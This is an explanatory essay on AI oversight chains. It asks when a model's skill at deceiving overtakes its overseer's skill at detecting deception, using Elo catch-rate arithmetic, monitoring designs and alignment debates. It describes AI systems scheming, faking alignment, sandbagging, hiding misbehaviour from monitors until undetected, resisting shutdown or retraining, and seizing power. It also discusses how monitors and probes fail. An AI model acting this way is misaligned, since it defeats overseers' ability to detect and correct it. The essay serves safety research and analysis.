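# When an AI's skill at deceiving overtakes its overseer's skill at detecting deception

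## What the crossing point is

Before a developer relies on a new AI model, someone has to check that it does what its makers intend. This gets harder as models become more capable than the people checking them. One proposed solution is a chain of checks. People test model 1 until they have good grounds to trust it. Model 1 then checks model 2, which is slightly more capable. If model 2 passes, it checks model 3, and so on up to models that no person could assess alone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight, or nested oversight for short.

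Developers already use single links of such a chain. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. The AI company Anthropic reviews internal use after the fact with models weaker than the ones they monitor, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes de IA* (2026).

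According to the small-steps argument, if the first model is trustworthy and each model can secure the next, then every model in the chain is trustworthy. The worry is that a model that only seems trustworthy could pass its check and then be used to check the next model.

An *overseer* is whoever checks a model, whether people, a weaker trusted model, or both, along with their tools. *Detection skill* is how well an overseer can tell a deceptive model from an honest one. *Deception skill* is how well a model can hide unwanted aims or actions from a given overseer, whether or not it ever tries. The *catch rate* is the probability that a check exposes a model that is deceiving the overseer. The *crossing point* is the capability level at which the model's deception skill equals the overseer's detection skill, so a check is as likely to miss a deceptive model as to expose it. The overseer's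 *margin* is the amount by which its detection skill exceeds the model's deception skill below that level.

### Being able to deceive and wanting to

A model past the crossing point could deceive its overseer, but whether it does depends on its aims. Researchers are most concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well under training and testing because that serves other aims it holds. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The designers want the robot to reach corner A, but the robot's own aim is to reach corner B. It will run five times, and training can alter it only after each of the first two runs. If it heads straight for B, training changes its aim to A and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three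 times. A robot that knows this can better achieve its original aim by behaving well until training stops.

The same paper sets three conditions for this. The model must have a goal that extends past the next adjustment to its parameters, the internal numbers that training changes. It must also have some idea of what training selects for, and expect, rightly or wrongly, that the threat of modification will eventually go away. A model that fails any of these conditions has no reason to pretend, however well it could do so.

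Dishonesty is a wider category than deceptive alignment. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child and will report good news whether or not it is true. Schemers want the business for their own purposes and pretend to be helpful until they have it. Deceptively aligned models correspond to the schemers. Because a schemer behaves like a saint during training, overseers cannot use that behaviour to tell the two apart.

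Most experiments on deception measure ability, not motive. Engels and colleagues, for example, instructed their models to play the deceiver, so their results show how well those models can hide something but very little about whether they would choose to.

A model's ability to deceive and its inclination to do so can also move in opposite directions. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, a news report on tests by OpenAI, says that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its own reasoning text in 60.9% of cases at one range of lengths, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet across a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags. On the face of it, the newer model is more able to mislead an overseer but less inclined to. However, flags record only the misbehaviour that was detected, so Astra may have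 drawn fewer because it misbehaved less or because it hid its misbehaviour better.

A crossing therefore does harm only if some model past it also has a motive to deceive. After the crossing, the overseer can no longer reliably tell whether a model has that motive, so safety depends more on whether training happened to produce honest models and less on the overseer's checks.

### What an overseer can examine

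UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts, and divides the available evidence into four kinds:

- the model's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes
- its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts
- its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a task
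- its messages to other AI systems

Overseers can also stage tests to see how the model behaves, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. This problem is called *evaluation awareness*.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind that summary, rates reasoning text as the most informative kind of evidence at present. Watching actions alone gives a baseline, which is adequate when a harmful act is obviously incriminating. Methods that look inside the model are less mature, although developers have begun to use the simplest of them, the *probe*. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property such as lying from the model's activations.

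In practice, overseers combine several of these. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes a monitoring system that starts with probes that screen for anything suspicious, at the risk of some false alarms. What the probes flag goes to an AI reviewer, along with a random 5% of what they clear, in case they missed something. The reviewer reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it raises a flag, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run its own code to test the evidence. The "overseer" here is the whole system, and its skill at detecting deception depends on every part.

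Researchers use the word *monitorability* for the degree to which a given model's unwanted behaviour shows up in the evidence available to its overseer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how far one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability can fall even when the overseer's skill stays the same.

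### Why the threshold is relative

Suppose a coding model slips an unwanted change into a long program. A busy person reading the finished code without help may well miss it, while a strong AI monitor that checks every line and the model's reasoning text may find it. The same model would then be past the crossing point for the person but short of it for the monitor, so a claim that a model "can evade oversight" is incomplete unless it specifies the overseer.

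The idea predates current models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* considers training methods that would inspect a model's internals and select against hidden aims. It raises the concern that the selection process might have to be better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them. Building such a process might require another trained system, which would present the same difficulty.

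Experiments support the idea that the crossing point depends on the overseer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when it had more computing time to think. It improved further when it could read the agent's reasoning, and extra computing time then helped more. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 language model as judges with the same four sizes as agents. For each size of agent, the judges had to distinguish 200 deceptive records of its work from 200 honest ones. Accuracy dropped substantially as the agents grew, and the smaller judges did notably worse than the larger ones. This would be expected if detection depends on the gap between the agent's skill and the judge's, though all sixteen pairings come from one family of models that is no longer near the frontier.

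Changing an overseer's tools can matter as much as changing the overseer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of them to conceal part of their ability in tests, and asked a second team to identify which ones. With 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and apply probes, the second team classified one of the five correctly. Given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the same models, it classified two correctly. One of these was a concealing model it had missed the first time, and the added tools made the difference in catching it. Two out of five is still worse than chance, however, and five models are far too few to estimate a catch rate.

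*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal version of the crossing point, describing every evaluator by the cases it cannot tell apart. If a model draws at least every distinction its evaluator draws, and knows how the evaluator perceives things, it can answer as though it saw no more than the evaluator does, and its answers will not reveal otherwise. If the model misses a distinction the evaluator draws, it must treat two different cases alike, and an evaluator that tries both will notice. Mahran argues that pressing the model harder does not change this, but that a sharper evaluator can, as can a second monitor that separates cases no existing monitor separates. The result covers only what is possible in principle, and a model that perceives enough to pass may still lack the competence to do it.

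### Elo ratings and the catch rate

Comparing the two skills requires a common scale, and Engels and colleagues used the Elo rating from chess. An *Elo rating* is a score computed from wins and losses, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Up to 14 language models played against one another in four games where one side hides something and the other tries to find it. One was the party game Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent by discussion and vote. In another, the overseer audits a program in which the deceiver has concealed an unwanted function. Every model played both roles and received a separate rating for each role in each game, so a model can rate high as a deceiver and low as an overseer, or the reverse.

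The catch rate follows from the two ratings:

catch rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((deceiver − overseer)/400))

At the crossing point the ratings are equal, so the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and the catch rate is 1/2. If the overseer leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the catch rate is 1/1.1, about 91%. If it trails by 400, the catch rate is 1/11, about 9%. Each additional 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of a catch by ten, so a lead of 200 gives about 76% and a lead of 800 about 99%. The 10 and the 400 are arbitrary conventions from chess.

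These numbers determine how strongly a pass counts as evidence of honesty. Suppose that one candidate model in ten is deceptive and that honest models always pass. If the overseer has a 400-point lead, the chance that a model which has passed is deceptive falls from 10% to 1%. At the crossing point it falls only to about 5%. With a 400-point deficit it stays above 9%, so the overseer has learned almost nothing from the check. The evidence weakens gradually as the overseer's lead shrinks and becomes a deficit, with no abrupt change at 50%, and a pass looks the same throughout.

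Only differences between Elo ratings within the same game are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every rating in a game changes no prediction, and a rating earned at Mafia does not transfer to auditing code. A catch rate also leaves out false alarms. An overseer that rejected every model would catch every deceiver but be useless, and in the first phase of the auditing game the investigators wrongly flagged all three honest models. A single rating also assumes that overseers can be ranked from worst to best. Mahran's framework gives a reason to doubt this, since two evaluators may each see something the other misses.

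### Where the views part

Suppose each model in a chain checks the next, and each new model is a little better than the last at both deceiving and detecting deception. Whether the overseers stay ahead depends first on which skill grows faster. If deception skill does, the chain could pass the crossing point gradually, without a sudden jump that would make it noticeable. Small enough steps might keep every overseer ahead of the model it checks if detection skill keeps pace.

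When a model acquires the motive to deceive also matters. If it does so while still bad at deceiving, people would catch clumsy deceivers first and have some warning, but a model that acquires the motive late might already be good enough to avoid detection. Whether a single crossing point exists is also disputed, because a model may be past it on one kind of task, or for one set of tools, and well short of it on another.

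Anyone running such a chain still needs to know whether measurements on today's models can locate the crossing point before a model reaches it, and how large a margin the overseer should keep in case they cannot.

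## The case that smooth progress still ends in undetected deception

The argument against relying on a chain of checks is that a deceptive model can eventually pass its check without anyone noticing, even if AI progress is smooth and each model is only slightly more capable than the one before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential version of this argument in 2014, calling it the *treacherous turn*.

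### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a scenario in which people draw the wrong lesson from real safety improvements. Driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents fall, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

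Bostrom argues that the relation between intelligence and safety can reverse. A weak AI with aims of its own does best by cooperating, and it gets better at cooperating as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win a conflict, it does better by attacking. The AI really did behave well before this point, but that record is a poor guide to how it will behave afterward.

The excerpt adds two variants. In one, an AI expects its developers to replace it with a similar system that has similar goals, so it doesn't need to survive for those goals to be pursued. It might even malfunction in a way that leads the engineers who investigate to trust its successor more. In the other, the AI has no plan to betray anyone at first. It tries to make the project's sponsor happy by being helpful, until it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

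*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses the term *suboptimality aligned* for cases like the sponsor's, in which a model has the wrong aim but behaves well because of some limitation, such as not yet having found a more effective strategy. Even an overseer with perfect detection skill would find no deceptive plan if it examined such a model early, because the model would not have one yet. This route to a treacherous turn therefore lies outside the question of when deception overtakes detection.

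The treacherous turn depends on power as well as concealment. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, ties it to an AI's ability to take things by force and to resist shutdown or changes to its goals. A model's skill at deceiving could overtake its overseer's skill at detecting deception long before the model could do either.

### The premises

Evan Hubinger's work on deceptive alignment supplies a further part of the argument. So do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Applied to a chain of checks, the whole argument runs as follows:

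1. General capability rises in small steps, and deception skill and detection skill both rise with it.
2. Deception skill rises faster, so at some level it overtakes the detection skill of even a slightly weaker overseer.
3. Some model at or past that level has aims its developers did not intend, and understands that they would retrain or replace it if they knew.
4. That model behaves well for as long as it expects to be caught, so its conduct gives no gradual warning.
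5. A model that passes its check becomes the overseer of the next model.
6. By the time the deception shows, the developers can no longer correct it.

If all six claims hold, a developer can follow the small-steps plan faithfully, see every model pass, and still end up relying on a deceptive one. Defenders of small steps accept that capability rises gradually and intend to use passing models as overseers, so the dispute is mostly about the other claims. The argument's proponents give the least detail on the claim that deception skill rises faster than detection skill.

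### Smooth ability and sudden behaviour

It may seem odd that behaviour could change abruptly if every underlying ability changes gradually. A forum exchange about an essay by Ajeya Cotra explains how it might. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), considers what happens if developers train one powerful model with human feedback on many kinds of difficult task, from software development to writing novels. One reader's reply to the discussion imagined such a model, called Alex, going through four stages:

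- Alex develops a crude picture of itself and its surroundings, and a general ability to plan for reward.
- Its understanding of people and of its own training improves, and so does its skill in conversation. All of this is useful for honest work, such as clearing up someone's misunderstanding of a scientific topic.
- Its planning sometimes turns up a deceptive option. Alex rejects the option because it judges, correctly, that it would probably fail.
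- Its abilities improve a little more, the same judgement comes out the other way, and Alex deceives its overseers successfully.

Alex's behaviour changes abruptly between the last two stages, even though its abilities do not. Its behaviour depends on whether the expected gain from deception exceeds the expected cost, and a small change can tip that comparison. The reply's writer was unsure whether a trained model would pursue reward in this way. The writer also thought overseers might prevent the final stage if they could recognise a model that considers deception and rejects it only because it is too risky.

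A numerical version appeared in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will act once the estimate reaches 23%. Nothing happens for 22 days. If a cautious company tricks the AI into overestimating its chance by five points, the AI acts on day 18, when its true chance is 18%. The company will probably contain it and learn something. But nobody outside the AI knows what its threshold is, or whether it has one.

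Barak replied that there would be many copies of an AI, and several companies with comparable systems. If each decides separately whether to act, some may well be caught. This is a good objection to the idea of a single AI waiting for the right moment to act. It is weaker if the copies share a threshold for acting and judge their chances the same way, since they would then all hold back.

### A two-line model

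How much the argument depends on the two growth rates is easier to see with numbers. Let *g* be a model's general capability, and measure both skills in Elo points. The figures are invented for illustration:

detection skill = 1800 + 0.8g

deception skill = 800 + 1.3g

Weak models in this example are far better at detecting than at deceiving, but each extra point of capability adds 0.8 points to detection and 1.3 to deception. The overseer is an earlier model whose capability is *s* points lower, so its detection skill is 1800 + 0.8(g − s). Subtracting the deception skill of the model it checks gives the overseer's lead:

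lead = 1000 − 0.8s − 0.5g

With steps of 100 points, the lead is 920 − 0.5g. The Elo formula then gives these catch rates:

| Capability of the checked model (g) | Overseer's lead | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 420 | 92% |
| 1400 | 220 | 78% |
| 1840 | 0 | 50% |
| 2240 | −200 | 24% |
| 2640 | −400 | 9% |

The overseer loses 50 Elo points at each step, which never lowers the catch rate by more than about seven percentage points, so there is no sudden drop to serve as an alarm.

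Smaller steps can delay a crossing caused by unequal slopes, but they cannot prevent it. The crossing comes at g = 2000 − 1.6s, which is 1840 for steps of 100 points and 1984 for steps of 10. Even an overseer exactly as capable as the model it checks would reach the crossing at 2000. Step size determines only how far the overseer trails the model. The 0.5g term comes from the difference between the slopes, and it grows with g however small the steps are.

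If both slopes are 0.8, the 0.5g term disappears. With steps of 100 points, the lead then stays at 920 indefinitely and the crossing never happens. Joshua Clymer's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares defends small steps, but that defense would hold only if conditions were close to these or the chain ended before the crossing.

The argument also requires deception skill to rise enough faster than detection skill to bring the crossing within developers' reach. If detection rises by 0.8 per point and deception by 0.9, the crossing moves from 1840 to 9200, which might be beyond anything developers ever build.

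Better tools for the overseer have a similar effect to smaller steps, though they can delay the crossing for longer. A one-off improvement worth 400 Elo points would move the crossing from 1840 to 2640. To avoid it altogether, developers would have to add another half a point of detection skill for every point of capability, which would make the slopes equal.

Real skills need not follow straight lines, and Engels and colleagues estimated actual slopes from their games. The model also assumes that every deceptive AI attempts something the overseer could catch. Suppose instead that an AI misbehaves only when it has at least a 90% chance of going undetected. With steps of 100 points, it would wait until g is about 2600, roughly 760 points past the crossing. Until then its record would look like an honest AI's, and an overseer that waited for failed attempts would see none unless the AI misjudged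 its skill and tried too early.

### What a passed check is worth

Take the earlier example, in which one model in ten is deceptive and honest models always pass, and suppose that developers check 1,000 models:

| Catch rate | Deceptive models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |

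The report reads "passed" in every row, and the overall pass rate can be misleading. It rises from 90.5% to 99.5% as the overseer gets worse, which developers could easily mistake for a sign that training is making their models more honest. In the discussion under Barak's essay, one of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expected this to happen in practice. The co-author wrote that as models get better at recognising tests, observed misbehaviour will fall towards zero and this will look like progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, commented there that developers can improve the alignment they are able to measure while the kinds of misalignment they cannot test for get worse.

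Repeating a check helps only to the extent that the results are independent. Ten independent checks that each catch 50% of deceptive models would together let through about one in a thousand, and the chance that a passing model is deceptive would fall to roughly 0.01%. But if whatever hides a model from one check also hides it from the other nine, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the chance remains 5.3%. Adding more tests of the same kind may therefore increase developers' confidence much more than it should.

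### How one miss affects later checks

In nested oversight, a model that passes becomes the next overseer, so one missed deception can undermine every later check. The catch rates above are for an overseer that is trying to catch deception. A deceptive overseer might clear its successor regardless of what it finds, so its skill at detection would not help. Its reports could look just like those of an honest overseer that had found nothing.

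Models may also help to build their successors. One commenter under Barak's essay described a model that could do moderate harm but holds off because people would respond by shutting it down. Meanwhile, it passes its aims to the next generation through the training data it writes. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the institute's views, says that plans to use unaligned AI to help align superintelligent AI are unsound.

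A chain can fail in this way well before the crossing point. In the two-line model, suppose that capability rises from 1000 to 1800 and each new model has a 10% chance of being deceptive. Whenever the overseer catches a deceptive model, the developers replace it with an honest one of equal capability. Steps of 100 points require eight checks, and the chance that at least one deceptive model gets through is about 19%. Steps of 50 points make each check more reliable but require sixteen of them, and the chance of a miss rises to about 29%. If halving the step also halves each model's chance of being deceptive, the chance of a miss is about 16%. Very small steps could therefore make things worse if deceptive aims arise anew with each training run, rather than in proportion to the capability that training adds.

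But a deceptive overseer may not protect a deceptive successor. The two may want different things, so the overseer might have good reason to expose a rival. Barak finds it unlikely that a model would identify with later models and wait several generations for one of them to act. The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied by asking how Barak's view would change if all scheming AIs were perfectly allied, so that none minded which of them took over. Greenblatt also suggested that researchers could try to create schemers whose goals are not allied, since these might be more willing to take risks or accept deals. A model seems more likely to share its predecessor's aims when developers train it from that predecessor, or on its output, than when they build the two separately.

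### Whether deception skill rises faster

MIRI argues that AI will get better at deception as it becomes more generally capable. As evidence, it cites a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which a model kept its secret instructions hidden during evaluations but reasoned poorly about when to lie. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1-preview. MIRI adds that because the first models to attempt deception are bad at it, some observers wrongly conclude the behaviour is harmless.

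This is good reason to think that deception skill rises, but not that it rises faster than detection skill, which should benefit from many of the same improvements. A model that understands people and code better can use that understanding to check another model's work as well as to mislead.

Skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detection, partly because an attacker needs only one approach that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. MIRI applies this to attempts by a superintelligent AI to take over, many of which it could prepare at once. Also, the more developers train against a detector, the less they may be able to rely on it. If they use it to reject models with worrying thoughts, the models that remain will include any whose worrying thoughts it cannot recognise. MIRI warns that this can drive such thoughts "underground".

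But the overseer can also need only one success. A model that hides an aim has to do so every time, and a single clear failure may expose it. Barak finds it implausible that models would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. A model with a 95% chance of passing any one check has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 independent ones. As with repeated tests, the strength of this reply depends on how independent the checks are.

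General considerations like these do not establish which slope is steeper or whether the difference is closer to 0.5 or 0.1, so the slopes would have to be measured.

### Where the motive would come from

A model can finish training with an unintended goal and no inclination to deceive. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of a training environment where the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which always lights it ten seconds later. A model whose goal is to press the button and a model whose goal is to light the lamp will behave identically there. Developers who select models by their behaviour cannot tell which one they have.

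*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk by Hubinger, explains how training might turn an unintended aim into a reason to deceive. Early on, a model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent trained to collect a gold coin that was always at the edge of the screen learned to head for the edge. As a model learns more about the world, its understanding of what its developers want may become more accurate than the substitutes it first learned. Acting on that understanding would improve its performance, so training pushes it to do so.

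Hubinger considers three ways this could happen. Training could refine the model's rough aims until they match the intended goal exactly, or it could replace them with the aim of doing whatever the developers want. Either may take many small corrections. Or training could keep the rough aims but extend them over the long term, so that the model aims to get coins indefinitely. Such a model can work out for itself that cooperating now will get it more coins later. It will then use everything it knows about its developers' wishes to behave well.

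Hubinger argues that deception is the shortest route to good performance. It is also stable, because a model that secretly wants stamps will behave in training just like one that secretly wants coins. Training therefore puts little pressure on either aim to change.

In another part of the talk, Hubinger reaches a similar conclusion by counting possible models. Only a few have the goal that developers intend, whereas a huge number of long-term aims would lead a model to behave well in training. If training tends to find models that are simple to specify, he expects it to favour deceptive ones when the intended goal is complicated. But training that favours fast models would work against deceptive ones, because they need extra computation to reason from their own aims to the behaviour their developers want.

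These arguments assume that the training task is complex and that doing well requires a model to understand its own situation. Hubinger guessed that models that only learn to predict text would not be deceptive, since prediction is a relatively simple goal. He expected the problem to arise sooner in models trained to act in the world, and developers now do a lot of that training. But the whole case depends on which solutions training tends to find, and Hubinger acknowledged that researchers know little about this.

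The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued the opposite in 2016. According to *Treacherous Turn*, he held that a system with limited resources would find human values easier to learn than to fake. Barak writes that today's models do sometimes scheme and lie, but that developers can often trace this to specific features of training, such as rewards for pleasing users or for passing coding tests. Barak expects any tendency to pursue hidden aims to change gradually from one model to the next, and to become visible well before it is catastrophic.

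But the argument does not require deceptive aims to be common. If each model had an independent 1% chance of having them, the chance that at least one in a series of 100 did would be about 63%. The timing of these aims matters more than how common they are. The argument is strongest if they appear late, or if early deceptive models are already cautious enough to wait before acting on them.

### One critical try

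Finding a deceptive model late is more serious if developers can't fix it and try again. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at some point developers would lose that chance. They separate the period before AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, or to resist correction, from the period after. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

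The supplement compares this to making a co-worker named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would make a good dictator of the whole country. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour proves little. Developers might try to make a weaker AI believe it has a real opportunity to seize power. But an AI that can be fooled this way differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity. And if an AI creates smarter successors, their internal workings will probably differ from those of the AI that researchers studied.

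Critics often reply that developers will learn a lot from earlier, survivable failures. Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) and adds that people sometimes get complex technical projects right the first time. The moon landing succeeded because engineers could first work in similar enough settings with lower stakes. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) argues that smooth progress should provide such settings, including ones where systems try to deceive and do it badly. Jan Leike of Anthropic told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can evolve step by step with the models.

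In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), several participants concluded that the two sides partly talk past each other. On their reading, Yudkowsky accepts that people learn something from earlier tries but doubts that they learn enough. One commenter observed that the disagreement is therefore quantitative, about how well lessons carry over, and that the post's historical analogies cannot settle it.

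Barak thinks lessons from earlier failures carry over well because developers never have to leap from harmless failures to catastrophic ones. They apply what they learned from problems 1 to *n* to problem *n* + 1, which is only slightly harder. This is reasonable as long as developers find out how they did on problem *n*. Once a model is better at deceiving than its overseer is at detecting deception, they often would not find out, because a deceptive model that escaped detection would look like a success. Each step could be as small as Barak expects and still build on an undetected mistake from the step before.

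Greenblatt described a scenario in which AIs above some capability level X can reliably hide their scheming, but AIs could take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study schemers only below X, but their methods would have to work up to Y. The most useful schemers to study would be those just below X, but they would also be the hardest to catch. If a new training method seemed to stop one of them from scheming, researchers could not be sure whether it had worked or had only made the AI slightly better at hiding. Greenblatt called this scenario relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. Barak agreed that scheming is among the harder problems to study, but expected experiments on current and upcoming models to yield useful insights, perhaps including that the problem is getting worse.

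## The case that small steps keep the overseer ahead

Defenders of small steps answer that no overseer ever has to check a model far more capable than itself. People need to secure only the first model, which can be about as capable as a person, and each model then secures the next. The AI-safety researcher Joshua Clymer makes this argument in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Carlsmith describes a similar process, with more doubts, in the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025).

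### The argument as an induction

Mathematicians use induction to prove that a statement holds for every whole number. They prove it for 1, then prove that whenever it holds for *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. The small-steps argument has the same structure:

- Base case: people can train and check model 1 well enough to know that it is trustworthy.
- Step: if model *n* is trustworthy, it can train and check model *n* + 1 well enough to make that model trustworthy too.

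If both hold, every model in the chain is trustworthy, including those that no person could assess. But unlike the step in a mathematical induction, which is proved for all *n*, this step is supported only by evidence from particular models, and it has to hold at levels of capability that no model has reached.

One forum commenter stated the argument as an induction, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 as the base case. For the inductive step, the commenter cited an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which people answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot and did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. This is encouraging, but the chatbot was only making mistakes and was not trying to hide anything.

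Much of the argument depends on what "trustworthy" means. Clymer describes a very high standard, the "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it could rule the world and would still leave democratic institutions in charge. Clymer thinks most people would fail it. Clymer prefers to start the argument with an AI that meets a much lower standard, reliably following instructions on hard research tasks like those it trained on. That AI could build one that follows instructions in more situations, and Clymer thinks this process might eventually produce an AI that passes the god emperor test. To seize power early on, an AI would have to disobey instructions on a task much like its training tasks. Clymer considers this less likely than misbehaviour by an AI that is suddenly put in charge of an army.

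Carlsmith divides the problem of making a single model safe into four parts. First, the model has to follow instructions wherever developers can safely test it, which requires them to evaluate its behaviour accurately. Second, it must not be faking this behaviour. Third, the behaviour has to carry over to situations where the model could do catastrophic harm. Fourth, the instructions have to rule out such harm. Carlsmith finds the second part the hardest, because a good enough schemer behaves just like a safe model. On this account, all four parts have to be solved for each model in the chain.

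People also disagree about whether the steps would stay small. In the discussion where the induction comment appeared, an Anthropic researcher objected that capability grows exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another participant replied that this depends on the units. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but on scales similar to Elo ratings their capability has risen roughly in a straight line. Elo-like units seem the better choice here, since the catch rate depends on a difference in ratings. But these scales measure general performance, and a constant gap there does not guarantee a constant gap between deception skill and detection skill.

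### From 12-month tasks to 24-month tasks

Clymer illustrates the step with research tasks, measured by how long they would take a human expert. Developers first train agents on machine-learning research tasks of about 12 months, where people can still reliably check that the agents follow instructions. The developers then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. That system then builds another that people can trust in other fields, such as leadership and diplomacy.

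For this to work, building a trustworthy 24-month agent must take no more than 12 months of expert work. More generally, if an agent can handle tasks of length *L*, securing a successor that can handle tasks of length 2*L* must take no longer than *L*.

Suppose securing the 24-month agent takes 9 months of work, which a 12-month agent can do. If the work doubles whenever task length doubles, the chain can continue indefinitely. The 24-month agent must do 18 months of work to secure its successor, and the 48-month agent must do 36. But if the work triples each time, the 24-month agent must do 27 months of work, which is more than it can manage. The first link would succeed in both cases, so developers could not tell from its success which case they were in.

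Clymer says only that the problem "does not obviously become much harder" as capability rises. The two-line model involves the same kind of comparison, since the overseer stays ahead indefinitely only if detection skill rises at least as fast as deception skill. Clymer and Carlsmith give several reasons to think a slightly weaker overseer could keep up.

### What might keep the overseer ahead

Clymer's main reason is that more labour becomes available for checking as AIs become more capable. As AIs do more work, people find that work harder to evaluate, but AIs also do more of the evaluating. Clymer imagines running 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in one year. Carlsmith argues in an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, that AIs could spend much of this time testing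 and improving the evaluation methods themselves. An AI overseer might also understand another model's internal workings better than a person could, because the two may "think" in the same language.

This labour helps only as much as it improves detection skill. In some research, each experiment depends on the last, so extra copies of the AI may not speed it up much. Clymer accepts that this could be a serious obstacle and suggests that AIs could help arrange a short pause in development. Even one year of automated research might achieve more than ten years of human research.

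Developers can also use many copies of an overseer to check one model. As with repeated tests, the benefit depends on how independent their mistakes are. If each copy has a 60% chance of correctly classifying a model as honest or deceptive, a majority vote of 101 independent copies will be right about 98% of the time. If the copies all make the same mistakes, the vote will still be right only 60% of the time.

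Copies of a model are unlikely to err independently. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that research agents make related errors because they share weights (their internal parameters), training processes and data. Carlsmith also doubts that numbers can make up for a large gap in ability, and asks whether a giant team of average online gig workers could work out how to evaluate research in string theory. Extra copies probably help most with searches, such as looking for a planted flaw in a huge program, where only one copy has to find it, and less with judgements that none of the copies can make.

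A third method is to give the overseer answers that the model does not have. Clymer's 12-month agents might collect hard forecasting questions from historical data. They can look up outcomes they could not have predicted, so they can train and grade a 24-month agent on these questions even though it is the better forecaster.

This works only for questions with known answers, and only if the stronger agent has not seen those answers in training. It also rewards accuracy, and a deceptive agent could be as accurate as an honest one. To test honesty similarly, the overseer would need to know something that the model might conceal. For example, the overseer could plant a flaw in some code and check whether the model reports it. But a model that recognised the test could report the planted flaw and not report real ones.

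Finally, checking work may be easier than producing it. Solving a large sudoku can take hours, while checking a finished one takes a minute or two. Carlsmith mentions this difference as one way around the gap between a weaker overseer and a stronger model. It is much less clear whether this applies to work as complicated as AI research, but computer scientists have proved surprisingly strong results about what a weak judge can check.

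### What a weak judge can check

The first of these results concerns *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power but may lie. The verifier can choose its questions at random. In *IP = PSPACE* (1992), Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Whatever strategy a lying prover uses, the verifier can make the chance of being fooled as small as it likes.

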